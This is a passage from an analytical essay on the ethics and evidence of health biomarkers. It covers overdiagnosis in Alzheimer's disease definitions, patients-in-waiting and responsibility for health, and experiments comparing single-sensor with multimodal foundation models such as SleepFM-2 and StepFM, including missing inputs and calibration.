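Hofmann's argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of people who are suffering now, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants an exception. It can't support a ban on acting on unfelt signs, because successful prevention is a counterexample. A child who gets a measles vaccine feels well beforehand, has a sore arm afterwards and will never know whether the vaccine made a difference. Hofmann agrees that prevention can be clearly warranted, for example when it averts suffering without taking help away from people who are already suffering. Making that a strict requirement would be too demanding, since almost any vaccination programme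 uses money and nurses that could have helped someone in pain. But it's reasonable to ask anyone who proposes acting on an unfelt sign for evidence that this does more good than harm.

High blood pressure meets that burden, although Hofmann lists it among the conditions that became diseases because doctors could detect and treat them. Raised pressure damages arteries, drugs lower it, and randomised trials have shown that people who take the drugs have fewer strokes and heart attacks. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also had a plausible mechanism, but they failed in a trial.

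Even a justified label can do harm. Hofmann and Svenaeus (2018), in *How medical technologies shape the experience of illness*, cite research in which people who knew they had hypertension, diabetes or an underactive thyroid rated their health as worse. They take this to suggest that a diagnosis can make people feel ill. That is plausible, but the association is weak evidence for it, because people who already feel unwell are also more likely to get tested.

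### Overdiagnosis and the definition of Alzheimer's disease

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. It differs from a false positive, where the person doesn't have the condition. Hofmann's example is ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. In some women these cells would never have caused trouble, but doctors usually can't tell which women those are, so they treat most women who have the condition.

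The same problem is at the centre of a dispute about Alzheimer's disease. Under the 1984 criteria, doctors could diagnose it only in people with symptoms and could confirm it only by examining brain tissue. Scans and spinal fluid tests later let doctors measure the proteins amyloid and tau in living people. Marianne Boenink and Lennart van der Molen trace what followed in a chapter of Schermer and Binney's *A Pragmatic Approach to Conceptualization of Health and Disease* (2024). In 2011 a US working group introduced "preclinical" Alzheimer's disease as a category for research. In 2018 its successor defined the disease by the proteins alone, so people with the proteins but no symptoms counted as already having Alzheimer's and being "at risk of future cognitive decline". A 2023 draft extended this definition to clinical practice and required only one abnormal core biomarker. Boenink and van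 der Molen call the reasoning almost circular, because under the draft the disease exists as soon as biomarkers can detect its earliest manifestation.

The draft met strong opposition, and the Alzheimer's Association's working group modified it slightly. The final version, *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), kept the biological definition but didn't recommend testing people without symptoms. The medical news site MDedge reported that the working group would change this recommendation if drugs now in trials prevented cognitive decline and won approval for preclinical disease. Clifford Jack, the lead author, defended the definition in Mayo Clinic's *Biology-based criteria for diagnosis, staging of Alzheimer's disease* by pointing out that medicine has long defined cancer, heart disease and diabetes by their biology.

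The International Working Group, a largely European panel of specialists, disagreed. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) argued for the group that a diagnosis requires symptoms as well as biomarkers. They would call most people who have the biomarkers but think normally "at risk". They make exceptions for people with certain rare inherited mutations, nearly all of whom develop symptoms, and for people whose pattern of biomarkers suggests that symptoms are close. The Alzheimer's Association's group had compared the disease with early cancer, which tends to progress fairly predictably. Dubois and colleagues accept that comparison only for the inherited form and for Down syndrome, which almost always leads to Alzheimer's dementia.

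They argue that the risk is much lower for other people who have the biomarkers but no symptoms. They cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with abnormal amyloid has a 21.9 percent lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, 1.7 times the roughly 13 percent risk of a man without it. So about 78 of 100 men with abnormal amyloid will never have Alzheimer's dementia. The Alzheimer's Association's definition counts all 100 as having the disease, which means most of the 78 are overdiagnosed (a few may develop milder symptoms). The International Working Group's definition counts the same men, on the same facts, as having a risk factor rather than a disease, so none of them is overdiagnosed.

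Reuben (2026) says in *Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* that nearly everyone with the biomarkers would develop symptoms if doctors followed them for 25 years, but that many will die first. That may be too strong, but it is compatible with a low lifetime risk. Whether a person was overdiagnosed would then depend partly on how long they live, which an amyloid test can't predict.

False positives are a separate problem, and Reuben warns that they are much more likely in healthy people. Suppose 1,000 people without symptoms, 100 of whom have amyloid, take a blood test that is right 90 percent of the time, both for people with amyloid and for people without it. The test correctly identifies 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. If the 21.9 percent figure applies, about 20 of the 90 correctly identified people will develop dementia and about 70 won't. A more accurate test could remove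 the 90 false positives, but it would still flag the 70 people who have amyloid and won't develop dementia.

The number of people affected could be very large. According to *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* (Terman, 2026), about 24 percent of older adults with normal cognition have abnormal amyloid. A diagnosis could affect their sense of who they are, their jobs or their insurance. Terman also sees weaknesses in the International Working Group's position. Waiting for symptoms may mean waiting until brain cells have died, and the group gives doctors no standard way to tell people they are at risk. Terman still prefers the group's definition until there is evidence that diagnosing people without symptoms helps them.

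Both sides compare Alzheimer's with heart disease. Jack uses heart disease as an example of a disease that doctors define biologically, while Dubois and colleagues compare clearing amyloid with treating vascular risk factors to prevent a heart attack. The second comparison seems more useful because it separates treatment from diagnosis. A doctor can prescribe a statin for high cholesterol without telling the patient that they have heart disease. If removing amyloid turned out to prevent dementia, doctors could offer it to people "at risk" just as easily as to people with "preclinical Alzheimer's disease".

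The dispute was still open in late 2026. In the conference abstract *Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* (2026), Jack and Frisoni, leading members of opposite camps, say the differences are not "just semantics" and call for a single definition. In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports that both sides consider a clinical diagnosis useful for medical decisions only once a person has symptoms. *From clinical judgment to biology* (2026), a clinician's opinion article, calls the International Working Group's position more prudent for everyday practice.

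A successful trial in people without symptoms could change this. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes a blood test from Roche and Lilly that identifies amyloid in patients who already have cognitive impairment, while a trial of Lilly's drug donanemab is testing whether earlier detection would help. The trial has 2,996 participants aged 55 to 80, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*. In November Reuben said that this kind of treatment was still unproven and that doctors had little to offer someone with a positive test and no symptoms. His caution is more credible because he expressed it in a series that Lilly sponsored.

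### What a combined score adds

Amyloid is a substance in the brain, and there are drugs that remove it. A combined score may not identify any such substance or anything a drug can remove. The last row of the table refers to the hypothetical phone app that gave its user a score of 0.37 for cognitive decline.

| Sign | What the number refers to | Can treatment change it? | Does changing it help people who feel well? |
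|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Pressure in the arteries | Yes | Yes, in randomised trials |
| Brain amyloid | A protein in the brain | Yes | Unknown; one trial failed and others are running |
| Combined score from walking, speech and typing | No single thing in the body | The score can change without any change in the disease | Unknown; nobody has tested it |

Suppose the user starts a brain-training course and the score falls to 0.29, just below an alert threshold of 0.30. For a drop in blood pressure, trials would give the doctor some idea of the health benefit. But this score might have fallen because the user got used to a new keyboard or stopped walking with a slow friend. The alert would stop whatever the cause, and with early fusion the doctor might not be able to tell why the score fell.

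A single-sensor index such as "ECG age" doesn't refer to a single quantity either, so this problem comes mostly from inference. Combining signals makes the problem worse because each added signal can change the score for reasons unrelated to illness. It also makes the problem worse when the combined score hides which signal changed.

However, combining signals can also help to meet the burden of proof. Hofmann's case for putting the present first rests on uncertainty, so a combined score that predicted dementia much better than walking speed alone would deserve more attention. Doctors also don't have to treat the score itself. They could use it to choose people for a brain scan, and the case for acting would then depend on what they could do about the scan's result. For people without symptoms, that currently depends on the unfinished amyloid trials.

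The number of conditions a system covers may matter more than the number of signals it uses. Dubois and colleagues point out that tests for other brain proteins are on the way. If a biomarker were enough for a diagnosis, a healthy older person could routinely receive two, three or more diagnoses of neurodegenerative disease. A foundation model could extend this problem to the rest of the body, even with data from a single wristband. If it produced 50 independent scores, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a healthy person would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one alert.

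### Patients-in-waiting

Haltaufderheide and colleagues worry that multimodal biomarkers will create "patients-in-waiting", people who are neither healthy nor ill while software monitors them for changes that may never lead to illness. Older tests can have a similar effect. Hofmann and Svenaeus describe how a positive genetic test for Huntington's disease can change a person's view of their life, their plans for children and their relationships with relatives before any symptoms appear. But a person with that result at least knows the disease will come, while someone with a 13 percent risk of decline doesn't know whether they will decline at all.

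Continuous monitoring also removes the decision about when a patient should learn a result, which a doctor can consider before ordering a test. Haltaufderheide and colleagues argue that with multimodal biomarkers nobody asks about the right time for a diagnosis, because "it simply happens". They have a point, but the cause is background monitoring, and a single-sensor step counter that runs all day can do the same. Designers could restore the decision by having the software wait until the user asks for a result.

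### Responsibility and blame

When people can know about a risk, others may expect them to manage it. Haltaufderheide and colleagues call this responsibilisation, the transfer of responsibility for health from institutions to individuals beyond what is reasonable and fair. They draw on the sociologist Nikolas Rose's idea of "biological citizens", whom society expects to look after their own biology as part of being good citizens. On this view, someone who ignores a warning from their phone may seem irresponsible, and someone who has no suitable phone or can't make sense of the data may seem uncooperative or even less deserving of care.

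This is a prediction about how people will behave, and the ethicists offer no data showing that it is happening. Still, combining signals could make the problem worse. Most people with high blood pressure hear the same short list of advice about salt, weight, alcohol and exercise, but a score that draws on walking, speech, typing and sleep could turn almost any daily habit into a possible failure of self-care. And if the model doesn't show what each signal contributed, users could be blamed for a bad score without knowing what to change.

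Rebecca Brown, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued against this kind of blame in *Against Moral Responsibilisation of Health* (2019). They think people's responsibility for their health-related behaviour is limited, so governments should generally avoid health campaigns that treat it as a moral matter. They propose a prudential responsibility instead. People usually have their own reasons to stay healthy, because health helps them do the things they care about. Someone who stops taking blood pressure tablets may be acting against their own interests, but on this view that is no reason for others to condemn them.

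This distinction is useful for combined scores, because a prudential reason to act depends on whether anything worth doing is available. A person with high blood pressure can take a tablet that works. If nothing is known to reduce the risk behind a score of 0.37, a person with that score has little prudential reason to try to lower it, and it would be odd to say they have a moral duty to do so.

### Self-knowledge and autonomy

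People who feel no symptoms may still have a reason to know their score. Haltaufderheide and colleagues accept that self-monitoring can increase autonomy by giving people more to know and act on. Dubois and colleagues say that many people with normal cognition already ask memory specialists about their risk, some because of their family history and others because they want to know. Terman says that supporters of early diagnosis see informed life planning as one of its benefits. Someone who learns that their risk is high could choose who will manage their money, take a long trip sooner or join a prevention trial, even if no effective drug exists. So the benefit that justifies looking for an unfelt sign doesn't have to be medical, though Hofmann's gradient gives little weight to nonmedical benefits.

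People who learn more about their bodies don't always feel more in control at first. Hofmann and Svenaeus quote a person with diabetes who wore an early continuous glucose monitor, a single-sensor device. For the first few weeks, the wearer "drowned in data", checking the readings obsessively and taking aggressive doses of insulin for slight rises, even though the readings weren't very accurate. The wearer came to see that the data should inform the treatment but not be the only basis for it. But this person knew they had diabetes, had insulin to treat it and could see within hours whether a dose had worked. A healthy person with a dementia score gets no such feedback, so they would find it much harder to learn how seriously to take the number.

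The argument from autonomy is strongest when the person has asked for the score and can keep it to themselves. It does not support calculating a risk the person never asked about, or passing it on to an employer. Some people would prefer not to know their risk, and they can keep that choice only if somebody asks them before the software tells them the result.

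## Experiments comparing one signal with many

In the invented example of typing and bedtimes, combining two signals revealed something that neither revealed alone. The most detailed experiment so far on whether real signals behave this way comes from sleep medicine. In polysomnography, a patient spends a night wearing sensors that simultaneously record brain waves, eye movements, heart rhythm, muscle activity, breathing and blood oxygen. Because the signals cover the same person over the same hours, researchers can leave some of them out and measure how much worse the predictions become.

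### Predicting disease from one night of sleep

*Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model trained on 235,865 of these recordings. The training combined the usual task of filling in hidden parts of the signal, here 55 percent of it, with a matching task. In the matching task, the model was given one group of signals, such as breathing, and had to pick out the other signals from the same night from those of other nights.

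The researchers then froze the model and trained a small extra network, called a head, to predict later diagnoses. They tested the predictions on 4,658 people at Stanford and 7,078 in a Harvard collection. They had trained the model on recordings from other Stanford patients but none from Harvard. They trained a separate head for each health system, so the experiment doesn't show that a head trained in one would work in the other.

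For each of 939 conditions, the researchers looked for first diagnoses between a week and six years after the recording. They scored the predictions with the C-index. Among pairs of patients in which one was diagnosed while the other was still free of the condition, it measures how often the diagnosed patient had the higher risk score. It uses the same scale as the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. SleepFM-2 reached at least 0.75 in both health systems for 188 of the 939 conditions.

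That is less impressive than it sounds, because the head also received each person's age, sex and body mass index (BMI). For irregular menstrual bleeding, the C-index at Stanford was 0.936, but age, sex and BMI alone reached 0.922. Thapa and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test of whether a score from the recording alone improved on a model that already had those three facts. It did for 133 of the 188 conditions.

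Passing can still mean very little improvement. The 133 include irregular menstrual bleeding and dementia. For dementia, the C-index was 0.890 at Stanford and 0.841 at Harvard, compared with 0.888 and 0.826 using age, sex and BMI alone. The recordings helped far more with end-stage kidney disease, where the C-index rose from 0.606 to 0.753 at Stanford and from 0.727 to 0.834 at Harvard, though only 32 people at Stanford and 58 at Harvard developed it. A few of the 133, such as having a pacemaker or taking aspirin long-term, aren't diseases.

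Averaged over all 939 conditions, SleepFM-2 scored 0.721 at Stanford and 0.706 at Harvard, compared with 0.683 and 0.665 for age, sex and BMI alone. Those three facts, which can be collected without a sleep recording, were therefore enough to achieve about four fifths of SleepFM-2's improvement over guessing.

### One channel against a dozen

The researchers ran the same frozen model on a single channel at a time, such as the heart's electrical trace (the ECG) or the effort of the chest in breathing. They then ran it on one channel of every type together, using twelve channels at Stanford and eleven at Harvard. Every run also included age, sex and BMI. The researchers included only people with no missing signals, which cut the Stanford test group to 2,798 and the Harvard group to 6,884.

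The table gives the average rise in C-index over age, sex and BMI alone. The percentages are shares of the combined run's rise.

| What the prediction used, besides age, sex and BMI | Stanford | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| All channel types together | 0.0240 | 0.0423 |
| Best single channel | 0.0166 (69%) | 0.0241 (57%) |
| Average of the separate scores | about 0.015 (63%) | about 0.016 (38%) |
| Separate scores with fitted weights | about 0.006 (27%) | about 0.015 (35%) |

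The combined run did slightly better than every single channel at both Stanford and Harvard. Among 1,000 pairs of patients, it would put about 24 more pairs in the right order than age, sex and BMI would at Stanford, and 42 more at Harvard. The best single channel would put 17 more in the right order at Stanford and 24 more at Harvard, so adding all the other signals contributes about 7 pairs in 1,000 at Stanford and 18 at Harvard. These are averages, so combining signals may help much more for some conditions and hardly at all for others.

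The comparison also measures only what extra signals add when someone uses the model, because even the single-channel runs relied on a model trained on all the signals. A model trained only on ECGs might do worse with an ECG because it never learned how the heart's activity relates to breathing, or better because it could specialise.

The best single channel was the ECG at Stanford and breathing effort at Harvard, and the channel rankings at the two places were only weakly correlated (0.25). This supports combining signals, since a developer who kept only the best signal at one hospital might drop the best one at another. It also complicates the rule that developers should collect only data with proven value, because a signal proven useful at one hospital may not be useful at the next.

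The results weaken the earlier hope that people could block an inference by withholding a signal, because single signals were informative on their own. At Stanford, a patient who shared only ECG data would still have provided, on average, about two thirds of what the full set of sensors added to the prediction. The optical pulse sensor, a type found in many watches, provided 64 percent.

The late-fusion results are harder to interpret. Late fusion, which averages the channels' separate scores, recovered only 63 percent of the combined gain at Stanford and 38 percent at Harvard. The rest of the gain appeared only when the prediction head received the joint representation, which encodes the signals through the night in five-minute steps.

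Synergy cannot explain all of that missing part, because both late-fusion methods also did worse than the best single channel. Ideal weights would at least match that channel by ignoring the others, so some of the shortfall must come from combining the scores badly. An average counts weak channels as much as strong ones, and good weights are hard to estimate for a condition with only a few dozen cases. Each separate score also reduced a whole night to one number, which can lose information even if the signals never interact. To isolate synergy, researchers would have to give two models the full representations and let only one of them use relations between signals.

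Studies of wearable devices also tend to favour combining signals. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on 27 measures from the Apple Watches and iPhones of about 162,000 people, including step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. Adding this model to an existing one for the watch's optical pulse signal improved predictions on most of 57 health tasks. *Frailty Estimation in Elderly Oncology Patients Using Multimodal Wearable Data* (2026) reports that activity, sleep and heart rhythm together estimated frailty in older cancer patients better than any two of them. However, its best result was a balanced accuracy of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so small differences between combinations are weak evidence that one is better.

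### A rival built from 480 named measurements

Thapa and colleagues also tested how much of the prediction required a learned representation. From the same recordings, they calculated 480 features that sleep researchers already use, such as the strength of each type of brain wave and the number of pauses in breathing. Of these, 138 describe how pairs of signals move together, measured as the share of one-minute windows in which one signal follows the other with a steady delay. A doctor could therefore look up the names and definitions of at least some relations between signals.

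With age, sex and BMI added, the 480 features reached an average C-index of 0.710 at Stanford and 0.677 at Harvard, against SleepFM-2's 0.721 and 0.706. That is roughly 70 percent of SleepFM-2's gain over age, sex and BMI at Stanford, but only about 30 percent at Harvard. (The shares are approximate because the comparisons used slightly different groups of people.)

These results matter for deciding when to accept an opaque model. Based on the Stanford result alone, a hospital would lose 0.011 on the C-index by using measurements that its doctors can name, and many doctors might accept that. At Harvard the loss would be 0.028. Even with the named measurements, doctors would not get a fully interpretable score, because the researchers also fed those 480 features through a neural network.

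Used alone, the features that describe relations between signals scored about the same (0.667 at Stanford and 0.626 at Harvard) as the features that describe brain waves (0.666 and 0.629). Both sets did worse than age, sex and BMI. However, about half of the relations were between different parts of the brain, so the comparison only partly tests the effect of combining different kinds of data.

### The general risk behind the named diseases

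Thapa and colleagues tested how much separate information a model's 939 risk scores contain about a person. They removed the variation that age, sex and BMI could explain, then looked for patterns shared by the adjusted scores using principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which people differ most. A single component accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in both health systems. A person's position on it was almost identical to their average risk across all 939 conditions, so the researchers call it the general-risk axis.

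People high on this axis tended to have weaker coordination between distant parts of the brain during sleep, and their sleep was harder to sort into clear stages. The researchers suggest that the axis may reflect ageing or frailty, but they caution against equating it with either. The main pattern in patients' earlier diagnoses explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the scores, so the axis isn't simply a count of existing illnesses. Part of the axis may come from the training method, because one head learned all 939 conditions at once, and a condition with only twenty or thirty cases provides little data to separate its score from the others.

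Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a sleep recording shows a raised risk of chronic kidney disease. The patient will probably take this as news about their kidneys. But they may also have raised scores for heart failure, cataracts and hundreds of other conditions, mainly because they are high on the general-risk axis. Another patient with the same kidney score may have ordinary scores for everything else. Both are at raised risk of kidney disease, but telling the first patient only that would mislead them about what the recording showed.

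The named scores do contain some specific information. Adding the general-risk axis to age, sex and BMI raised the average C-index by 0.023 at Stanford and 0.016 at Harvard, and adding each condition's own score raised it by a further 0.014 and 0.012. An honest report could therefore give the general risk first and then say how far the kidney score differs from what that risk would predict. It is unclear what the patient could do about the general risk. Researchers don't yet know whether it is stable from night to night or whether anything people can change affects it.

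The shared component also changes the earlier false-alarm calculation, which assumed 50 independent scores. If the scores share a large component, fewer healthy people will get an alert, but those who do will tend to get several. A patient might then think a heart score and a kidney score confirm each other, when both mostly reflect the same pattern in the same night's sleep.

The difficulty comes from using one representation to predict hundreds of conditions, not from having many sensors. Thapa and colleagues point to earlier work that found a similar structure in a model of wrist movement alone.

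### Step counts alone

Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, built a foundation model, StepFM, that uses only step counts. They trained it on data from about 14,000 people in a US health survey, who each wore a wrist accelerometer for a week. Other researchers' software had already converted the accelerometer readings into steps per minute. The model learned to predict the next hour's steps and to summarise habits, such as how much a person sits and how much their activity varies from day to day.

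The researchers then tested how well StepFM could recognise 21 conditions, most of them self-reported. Its average AUROC was 0.732. It did best on diabetes (0.851) and heart failure (0.832) and less well on depression (0.664). On average, it beat all five rival pretrained models, including NormWear (0.708), which was designed for several kinds of sensor, including pulse, heart, brain and movement sensors.

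This result doesn't establish that one signal is better than many, because NormWear and Pulse-PPG apparently also received only step counts. Wu and colleagues don't specify what data each competing model received, and step counts are the only sensor data they describe for this test. Pulse-PPG, a model for optical pulse signals, scored 0.595, but that isn't evidence against pulse signals if it never received any. The experiment shows that a model designed for step counts handles them better than models designed for other data, but not how much a pulse signal from the same people would have added.

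Simple methods also did well with the same data. A logistic regression on 99 hand-made step features averaged 0.707, almost the same as NormWear. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with up to 19 channels of phone and watch data from 11,894 people. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, remained highly competitive with foundation models when carefully tuned.

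StepFM's results may largely reflect age. Older people tend to walk less and have more heart failure, so a model could do fairly well just by estimating age from someone's steps. Wu and colleagues give no baseline for age and sex, and SleepFM-2's dementia results show how much such a baseline can explain. The participants also already had the conditions. A stroke may make someone walk less, and recognising that change is easier than predicting the stroke. In a separate group of 72 people in the United Kingdom with only hourly step counts, StepFM's AUROC for cognitive impairment was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

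Even so, the experiment shows how much structure one signal can contain. Wu and colleagues gave the model the time of day, because the same number of steps can mean different things at noon and at 3 a.m. Together with a finer scale for low step counts, this raised the average AUROC from 0.701 to 0.710. Adding the minute-by-minute pattern within each hour raised it to 0.728. The full model's average rose from 0.693 with one day of steps to 0.732 with a week, and its AUROC for depression rose from 0.597 to 0.664. A rule that limited the number of sensors but not the length of the recording would therefore still allow a good deal of inference.

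Step counts reveal less than raw movement data about what a person is doing from second to second, and the paper describes step data as "inherently privacy-preserving". But collecting less detail prevents an inference only if the inference requires the missing detail. A company that can recognise diabetes from a week of steps has still learned something that most people would consider private.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* that developers should collect more data. Most models work from short stretches of data, they say, and should instead combine several signals with long personal histories and information about context, which would help to explain why a pattern arises. StepFM supports using longer histories, since a week of data worked better than a day. Context could also prevent mistakes, for example by showing that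 someone who walks at 3 a.m. works nights, but the company would then have to know about the person's job as well as their steps.

### Many signals in training, one on the wrist

A model trained on one set of sensors can work with another. Thapa and colleagues tested SleepFM-2 on wrist accelerometer data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, although the model had never received accelerometer data. Because a wrist moves slightly with every breath and heartbeat, the researchers could filter the movement into a slow part that stood in for breathing and a faster part that stood in for the heartbeat. They fed these into the model's usual inputs for breathing sensors and the ECG, and also included the raw movement. They left the model unchanged and trained only a new head, using data from 87,652 people.

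In 5,192 other participants, SleepFM-2 had an average C-index of 0.687 across 388 outcomes. Two models originally trained on wrist accelerometer data together reached 0.688, a difference that could be due to chance. All the models also used age, sex and BMI. For heart failure, SleepFM-2 scored 0.860 and the accelerometer models 0.873. For Parkinson's disease, they scored 0.854 and 0.899, but there were so few cases that this difference could also be due to chance.

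By the definition used here, the result is a single-sensor biomarker, because the person provides only accelerometer data. But the accelerometer picks up traces of movement, breathing and heartbeat, and the model learned how to use them from recordings of other people's brain waves, heart rhythms and breathing. Someone who agrees to wear a wristband but refuses every other sensor can't control what those recordings allow the model to infer. The number of sensors a person wears is therefore a poor guide to how much a company could find out about them.

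However, models trained only on wrist data made these predictions just as well, so training on many signals wasn't necessary. It may matter more when data are scarce. The researchers also used wrist movement to identify sleep stages in six smaller datasets, with about 450 people in all. The pretrained model reached AUROCs between 0.708 and 0.852, compared with 0.590 to 0.690 for the same network without pretraining. A model pretrained only on wrist data might have helped as much, but the result suggests that a small company could borrow a model from sleep medicine and use it to infer things it could not have learned from its own data.

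### Patients and populations beyond the experiments

In all these experiments, success means a better match with a diagnosis, a questionnaire or another measurement. Thapa and colleagues worked from existing records, so no patient in their disease study received a score and no doctor acted on one. Ranking 24 more pairs correctly in every 1,000 might lead to earlier treatment, or to more scans for people who would have stayed well. The C-index doesn't measure what happens after the prediction, so it can't show which of these would result.

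A diagnosis made after the sleep recording also doesn't prove that the disease began after it. The researchers excluded conditions that appeared in medical records before the recording or within seven days of it. But a doctor who suspects heart trouble might order a sleep study and enter the heart diagnosis three weeks afterwards. This could count as a correct prediction even though the patient already had the disease. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the signals may reflect unrecognised disease or the effects of treatment.

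The results also depend on who was studied. The Stanford and Harvard patients had sleep studies because of a suspected sleep disorder or a related problem, and the researchers did not fully check whether the model works equally well across demographic and social groups. Studies that recruit through phones reach people outside sleep clinics, but their data also have gaps. In the *OpenMHC* data, 77 percent of participants were male, 82 percent were white, and half contributed no more than about eight days of recordings. Schuetz and colleagues warn against treating their health tasks as diagnosis, screening or prediction of future risk.

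The UK Biobank test covers future diagnoses in people who were not selected by a sleep clinic, but those participants wore only one sensor. The direct comparison between one signal and a dozen comes entirely from patients whose doctors had referred them for a sleep study. In healthy people who wear a watch, the extra signals could add either more or less than they did at Stanford and Harvard.

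## Experiments on missing inputs and on explaining a combined score

People call a health score opaque either because nobody can tell why the model gave it or because nobody can tell when it is wrong. Either problem can occur without the other. Few people who use a home pregnancy test could explain its chemistry, but the leaflet lists how often it is wrong. A doctor could follow every step of a late-fusion score, a plain weighted average of walking, speech and typing scores, and still not know that the user had blocked the microphone for a week and the software had filled the gap with a made-up speech score.

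### Models that lose an input

A combined score uses more inputs than a single-sensor score, so more of them can be missing. A watch battery may die, a user may refuse access to the microphone, or a clinic may have no scanner. The software then has to insert a placeholder such as zero, estimate the missing signal, or use only the remaining inputs.

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared six fusion models on nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples, ranging from intensive care records to wrist-sensor data. They removed either whole channels or stretches of time within each channel, at rates of 20 and 50 percent. In most of the 810 runs, the training data had the same gaps as the test data, so the models could adapt to them during training.

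Two models that perform about equally well on complete data can differ a lot when inputs are missing, so a hospital that compared them only on complete recordings would have little reason to prefer either. In one dataset, the models Maestro and ShaSpec had to recognise nine everyday activities from nine channels of wearable data. With all channels present, their AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.959. With half the channels missing, Maestro's fell to 0.864 and ShaSpec's to 0.936. The difference was larger on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. Maestro's F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.501, while ShaSpec's fell from 0.735 to 0.645.

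On a collection of heart recordings, reconstructing missing data with a generative model helped when part of a channel was missing, but lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.028 when a whole channel was missing. The model worked on each channel separately, so it had no data to work from when a channel was empty.

One of the *MuteBench* experiments removed inputs only after training. The researchers trained three models on one collection of ECGs, fitted a final layer to complete recordings from another, and then removed half the leads (the separate electrical views of the heart that make up an ECG). The AUROCs fell from 0.832 to 0.799, from 0.766 to 0.753 and from 0.729 to 0.658. All the leads belong to the same modality, so a single-sensor biomarker can also perform worse when part of its input is missing.

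A model may also do badly because it has learned to depend on the input it loses. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, trained models on text and images together and then removed the image from every test case. They compared each model with a matching one trained on text alone. In 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, the model with both inputs did best, the text-only model came next and the model that had lost its image came last. Losing the image lowered the F1 score by an average of 4.74 points out of 100, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29.

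Models that let text and images interact more closely tended to lose more performance when an input was missing. Early fusion, which can detect joint patterns, may therefore also make a model more fragile. Only one of the three main datasets is medical (it pairs chest X-rays with text), so the size of the loss may be different for health scores. But if the ordering holds, someone who refuses microphone access would be better off with a plain model built for walking and typing than with the full model run without speech data.

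### Silent failures

An AUROC or F1 score doesn't show whether anyone could have noticed a model's errors. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this for a model that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The model uses an ECG and an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound scan of the heart. They trained it on both, then blanked out one input at a time and tested it on 245 examinations it had not seen.

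| Inputs at the time of use | Average error, in percentage points | AUROC for an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less |
|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram and ECG | 10.28 | 0.766 |
| Echocardiogram only | 15.13 | 0.750 |
| ECG only | 18.57 | 0.693 |

Without the ECG, the AUROC hardly changed, but the average error grew by nearly half. AUROC only measures how well the model ranks patients, so it doesn't reflect an error that shifts every patient's estimate equally. Such an error matters to patients because doctors use an ejection fraction of 40 percent as a cut-off for one type of heart failure.

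Suppose a patient's true value is 35 percent, and the full model estimates 37. If the model estimates 42 without the echocardiogram, it misses the heart failure, but the result is close enough to the cut-off that a careful doctor might check it. Bui and colleagues call this a loud failure. They call it a silent failure if the estimate is instead 58, because nothing about that result would prompt a doctor to check it.

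In simulated data, about 31 percent of the failures caused by removing the echocardiogram were silent, as were about 32 percent of those caused by removing the ECG. The other two-thirds would be noticed only if somebody was checking results near the cut-off. Because the researchers had built the relationship between the signals into the simulated data, these figures show that the method works but not how often real patients would be misled. The researchers had not yet counted silent failures in the real examinations or compared errors by sex, age or race.

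Distance from a cut-off is a rough substitute for a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration in real patients. The models used clinical records, biological samples and MRI measurements to sort people into normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The researchers left out cognitive test scores because doctors had used them to make the diagnoses. All nine existing models became overconfident at higher confidence levels. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 5.6 to 17.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the researchers' own model, which they trained on several plausible versions of each missing test.

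Missing tests weren't the only cause of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In one existing model, Flex-MoE, the gap was 7.3 points with clinical records alone and 17.6 points with all three kinds of data. Its accuracy rose only from 49.8 to 56.1 percent, so the extra data increased its confidence more than its accuracy. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (2026) reports that adding chest X-rays to health records generally improved the ranking of patients but didn't consistently improve calibration. *Missing Modality-Aware Calibration for Trustworthy Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) found that, with some scans missing, the more accurate of two models had less reliable confidence estimates.

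Nguyen and colleagues tried a fairly easy remedy, adjusting each model's confidence separately for every combination of tests. This brought all the models close to good calibration on the original group of patients, but in two other groups, gaps of about 4 to 20 points remained.

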